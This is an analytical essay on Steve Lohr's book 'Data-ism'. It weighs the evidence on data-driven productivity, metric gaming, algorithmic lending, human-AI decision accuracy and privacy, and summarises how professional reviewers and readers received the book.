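Studies of many companies can include those that failed in using data and those that never tried. For the 2011 study behind Lohr's 5 to 6 percent productivity figure, Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Heekyung Kim asked 179 large listed companies how much they used data to make decisions and develop products. They compared each firm's output with the output expected from its workers, capital and spending on information technology. At a company with $10 billion in annual output, a 5 percent difference would be worth $500 million a year.

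To separate cause from effect, the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that uses only those differences in data use that productivity could not have caused. They concluded that reverse causation did not explain their result. The method works only if the factors behind those differences affect productivity solely through data use. Nobody can fully verify that with a survey of existing firms, because good management could influence almost everything a firm does.

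Later research used much larger samples. In *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, published in 2022, Rembrand Koning, Sharique Hasan and Aaron Chatterji followed about 35,000 start-ups and recorded when they adopted A/B testing tools. After a year of use, the tools were associated with 30 to 100 percent better performance. Performance was measured mainly by website visits, and more visits do not necessarily mean more profit. The tools were not assigned at random, so some start-ups may have begun testing because they were already preparing to grow.

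Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran studied more than 30,000 American factories in *The Power of Prediction*, published in 2021. Their data came from a Census Bureau survey, so the sample was far more representative than a reporter's selection or a group of large listed firms. Factories that used predictive analytics (software that forecasts things such as demand or equipment failures) had higher sales than similar factories that did not. The gain was measurable only in factories that also had substantial information technology, educated workers or a production process designed for an efficient, steady flow.

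## What dangers does Lohr see, and did reviewers think he took them seriously?

Lohr does not think more data always leads to better decisions. He warns that companies may measure the wrong things, undervalue intuition, leave too much to algorithms and invade people's privacy. He discusses these dangers briefly in his essay for Porchlight Books and at greater length in *Civility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lohr, 2016), a speech he gave in November 2015.

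### Measuring what is easy

Lohr sees truth in both the business maxim "You can't manage what you can't measure" and the saying, which he credits to the sociologist William Bruce Cameron, that some things that count cannot be counted. He worries that managers will measure whatever is easiest. A call centre, for example, can easily record how long each call lasts but has more trouble finding out whether the caller's problem was solved. If managers reward short calls, staff can earn the reward by hurrying difficult customers off the phone.

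Lohr describes how people game a measure to hit the desired number, which he calls Campbell's law after Donald Campbell, a social psychologist who studied the behaviour. His examples are body counts in the Vietnam War, crime statistics in some police departments and companies' quarterly earnings. He also asks whether data analysis could become a digital version of Taylorism, which he considers a good idea that its followers took too far by pursuing only labour efficiency.

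Lohr answers that the new tools can measure an organisation in finer detail and more broadly, so they should widen a manager's view. This is partly convincing. If a call centre also tracked repeat calls, its managers would notice customers ringing back with the same problem. But staff game a number because rewards depend on it, and collecting more data does not remove those rewards. Managers would still have to decide which measures matter most.

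### Intuition as data

Lohr defends intuition by describing it as a kind of data analysis. In a 2012 column, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Analytics and Intuition*, he called it "large amounts of data of all kinds filtered through a human brain". He added that this data cannot easily be put into numbers, "or at least not yet".

His main example is Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder. When Jobs showed the iPad to Times journalists in 2010, an editor asked how much market research had gone into it. "None," Jobs replied, adding that it was not consumers' job to know what they wanted. Lohr attributes Jobs's judgement to curiosity, experience and hard work.

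The description leaves room for intuition within data-ism, but it gives a manager no way to decide whose intuition to trust. Experience can be a biased sample, as Buchman noted of doctors who remember their latest patient best. Jobs is also an unusually successful example, and other executives have been just as confident about products that failed. A company could learn more by asking its designers to write down sales forecasts before each launch and checking them afterwards.

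### When people should check an algorithm

In 2012 Lohr worried more that the algorithms shaping his digital world were too simple-minded than that they were too smart. Big data was then used mainly for marketing, where mistakes do little damage. Claudia Perlich, a data scientist at an advertising start-up, told him that if her algorithm was wrong, somebody saw the wrong advertisement, which was not like a false positive for breast cancer.

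By 2015 companies were beginning to use similar methods in medical diagnosis, crime prevention and lending. In a Times article that April, *If Algorithms Know All, How Much Should Humans Help?* (2015), Lohr asked when such uses need close human supervision. He reported that the question had led to a research field called algorithmic accountability, and that civil-rights groups were studying both the pitfalls and the potential of data science. One of their leaders, Wade Henderson of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, thought big data could bring everyone more safety and economic opportunity.

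Lending is the case Lohr explains most fully. Some start-ups looked beyond credit history to applicants' social network connections, or even how they filled out an online form. The lenders said this predicted repayment more accurately and could save borrowers billions of dollars. But Rajeev Date, who invested in such companies and had been a senior consumer-finance regulator, found it "disquieting" that an applicant would have no idea why the software made its decision. Danny Hillis, an expert on artificial intelligence, told Lohr that society would accept these systems only if they came with "story telling", which Lohr took to mean an understandable account of how the software reached its decision.

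Lohr concludes that people should be guided by the technology and not ruled by it, but he does not say how a loan officer should treat a recommendation that seems wrong. An officer who approves whatever the software suggests is in effect ruled by it, but often overruling it without good reason may make the decisions worse.

### Do people and algorithms do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together did the same task. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. On a test where scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, the second difference would be about 2 points.

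The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination usually beat both. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
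| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. The researchers suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when the software is wrong. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is the arrangement Lohr recommends.

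Experts can misuse advice too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although a doctor and a program looking at the same scan may make the same mistake.

More recent experiments had similar results. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on 420 papers about generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

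The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence of a general pattern. However, AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. The 2024 analysis is also closer to Lohr's subject, because it mostly covers systems that predict or classify, as a lender's algorithm does.

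Doctors usually do better with AI help than alone. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, unaided doctors found 73 percent of fractures, and AI help added 13 percentage points without causing more false alarms. Two groups of junior doctors gained 26 points. The results for cancer scans are less certain. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, doctors with AI were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

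Few medical studies of doctors using AI also test the AI alone, and those that do give little sign that the doctor adds accuracy. The review *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* found that AI alone detected 89 percent of fractures, doctors with AI 88 percent and unaided doctors 83 percent. Only three studies measured doctors with AI, so the one-point gap means little. In the randomised trial *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the trial was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

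Lohr's advice therefore compares well with ignoring the algorithm, but it is less convincing as a rule that a person should always have the last word. If only accuracy matters and the software is clearly better, a company will often get better results by following it.

There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. An applicant who is refused a loan may want someone to hear an appeal, and a court may need to know who is responsible for a mistake. The experiments did not measure either of these considerations. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that full automation may be impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and in that case the useful comparison is between people using AI and people working alone.

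A better approach may be to divide the work. A lender could let software calculate the risk of default while an employee checks whether the applicant's records are correct. In 2024 the researchers found only three experiments in which people and AI did separate parts of a task, too few for a firm conclusion. The 2026 analysis linked dividing the work to better results, but the studies differed in many other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments.

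Hillis thought explanations essential, but the evidence on them is mixed. They made no significant difference to performance in the 2024 analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one. Even an explanation that does not improve accuracy could help a rejected applicant find a mistake and challenge the decision.

### Privacy and surveillance

Before the book, Lohr had written about privacy in a March 2013 Times article. He remarked there that surveillance made possible by data "could leave George Orwell in the dust", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Increasing Calls for a Big Data Dialog*. He reported that executives and privacy experts agreed on a combination of new rules and technical tools. Research published the next day showed that technical tools have limits, finding that it was fairly easy to identify people in location records even after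 their names had been removed.

The book's tenth chapter, "The Prying Eyes of Big Data", is about privacy. In his speech later that year, Lohr called the threat "real, and troubling" and said the technology had made unchecked surveillance by governments and companies possible. But he expected society to adapt, as it had before. When Kodak's handheld cameras let people photograph strangers on beaches and in ballrooms, the public called the photographers "camera fiends", then gradually came to expect less privacy in public places. When governments and companies built databases on mainframe computers in the 1960s, critics such as Vance Packard, who wrote *The Naked Society* (1964), warned of the danger, and lawmakers restricted what data organisations could collect and how they could use it.

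Lohr predicts a similar "imperfect balance" for big data, in which most people think the benefits are worth the costs. His examples are less reassuring than he suggests. People got used to snapshot cameras but may still have lost something. A camera in 1900 also took one picture at a time, usually in plain view, while a phone can record its owner's movements all day.

### Are the risks like those of fire and cars?

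In his essay, Lohr concludes that the risks of big data "seem manageable" and that its potential benefits are enormous. He compares big data to fire, which cooks food but can burn down a hut, and to cars, which pollute and kill but also give people freedom and widen markets. He thinks the outcome depends mainly on how people choose to use the technology.

The comparison is a useful reminder that people can reduce a technology's harms without giving it up. Driving tests, seat belts and limits on exhaust fumes made cars safer and cleaner, which fits Lohr's call for rules as well as tools. But these measures took decades, and many people died in the meantime. Lohr offers no evidence that companies or governments will act faster this time.

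The harms of big data are also harder to notice and trace than a fire or a car crash. If an algorithm turns down someone's loan application, they may never learn which data counted against them, or that the data was wrong. *Three Paradoxes of Big Data* (2013) calls this the transparency paradox, because big data is supposed to make the world more transparent, but companies collect it invisibly and analyse it with opaque tools. People are unlikely to demand rules against a harm they do not know about.

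The privacy risks of data are more like air pollution than like fires or crashes. Exhaust fumes harm people who do not drive, and a sick person cannot trace the illness to one car. Similarly, a lender that looks at social networks judges applicants partly by their friends, who never agreed to help assess anyone's credit. Customers probably cannot protect their privacy through careful individual choices, just as careful driving could not have solved air pollution.

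### What the reviewers thought

Professional reviewers disagreed about how seriously Lohr took these problems. In January 2015, Publishers Weekly called the book "nuanced" and said Lohr was not "a mere cheerleader" for information. The reviewer noted his call for humility about what people can measure and his warning that complex algorithms can make harmful and mistaken predictions.

In *Big Data*, a review of three books for Nature, the science writer Charles Seife (2015) was more critical. He thought that neither Lohr nor Christine Borgman, who had written about data in research, really addressed the scale of the subject. In his view, big data is above all a social revolution, because people now do almost everything through computers, from talking to friends to reading a book. He preferred *Data and Goliath* by the security expert Bruce Schneier, which describes how stored records of ordinary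 life change people's relations with governments, companies and one another.

Lohr's writing largely supports Seife's criticism. His essay deals with privacy and surveillance in a single sentence, then calls them "management challenges for business, society, and individuals". That phrase presents surveillance as something for organisations to handle well and omits the power it gives them over the people they watch. The criticism is less fair to the speech, which discusses loan applicants who cannot find out why a lender rejected them. Seife's evidence is also not always strong. He cites Google Trends to show that interest in privacy fell 50 percent over a decade, but people may search for a word less often and still care about it.

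Other notices were short and mostly favourable. Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data, compared data to oil and described the economic benefits of relying on data, but mentioned no harms. The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, emphasised the short biographies of mathematicians. Lohr persuaded the Washington Post's reviewer that big data was only now coming of age and still had "a lot of maturing" to do, according to a line reprinted by the bookseller Book Curl. Library Journal credited him with explaining big data's "potential downside", according to Open Road Media, which sells the e-book. Sellers choose such lines to attract buyers, so they may omit the reviewers' criticisms.

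Endorsements are weaker evidence than reviews, because publishers ask for them to sell a book. Book Curl prints both under the heading "Trade Review". Two of the endorsers, Hal Varian and Eric Schmidt, held senior posts at Google, which earns most of its money from advertising based on data, though Varian did mention the "perils" of big data. Brynjolfsson called Lohr a "trusted, insightful guide", but he is one of Lohr's main sources.

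### What ordinary readers thought

About 550 Goodreads users have rated the book, giving it an average of 3.46 out of 5. Nearly half gave it four or five stars, and 13 percent gave it one or two. The ratings are weak evidence of quality, because readers choose whether to leave one, and a low score may only mean that the reader expected a different kind of book. Readers' written comments are more informative.

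Many readers complained about the amount of biography. One did not care what Hammerbacher's parents were called or what he wore to an interview. The blog post *Lohr, Steve (2015): Data-ism* (2017) praises the book as accessible and balanced but objects to a passage about how a man's moustache goes with his tie. The complaint is partly fair, since much of the excerpt about Hammerbacher covers his career. But other readers enjoyed the profiles, and Hammerbacher's move from finance to Facebook to medicine helps explain how methods spread from one field to another.

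Readers who worked with data often found little that was new. A blogger on financial markets described *Data-ism* (2015) as "light on technology" but still interesting. The description is accurate, but the lack of technical detail matters less for the managers Lohr mainly has in mind, who need curiosity more than statistics. They would still have benefited from a fuller account of how an analysis goes wrong, for example when a shop credits a catalogue with sales that came from customers' loyalty.

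The criticism most relevant to Lohr's argument is that he says too little about harm. One Goodreads reader counted fewer than 20 pages on the "dark side" that the publisher's description promises, and another thought the book reduced the drawbacks to a few quotations. A data analyst who reviewed the book on the blog Edge Induced Cohesion in August 2015 enjoyed it and called it relatively optimistic despite its warnings, but concluded that big data was more likely to enslave people than to free them.

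The page count is plausible, since the book's eleven chapters average about 23 pages and only the tenth has a title about harm. Lohr also relies on quotations where he most needs evidence. Date's and Hillis's remarks explain why an unexplained refusal is troubling, but Lohr does not say how often the new lenders wrongly turned people down, or whether they did so more often than banks using credit histories. Without such figures, readers cannot tell whether the risks are as manageable as he thinks.
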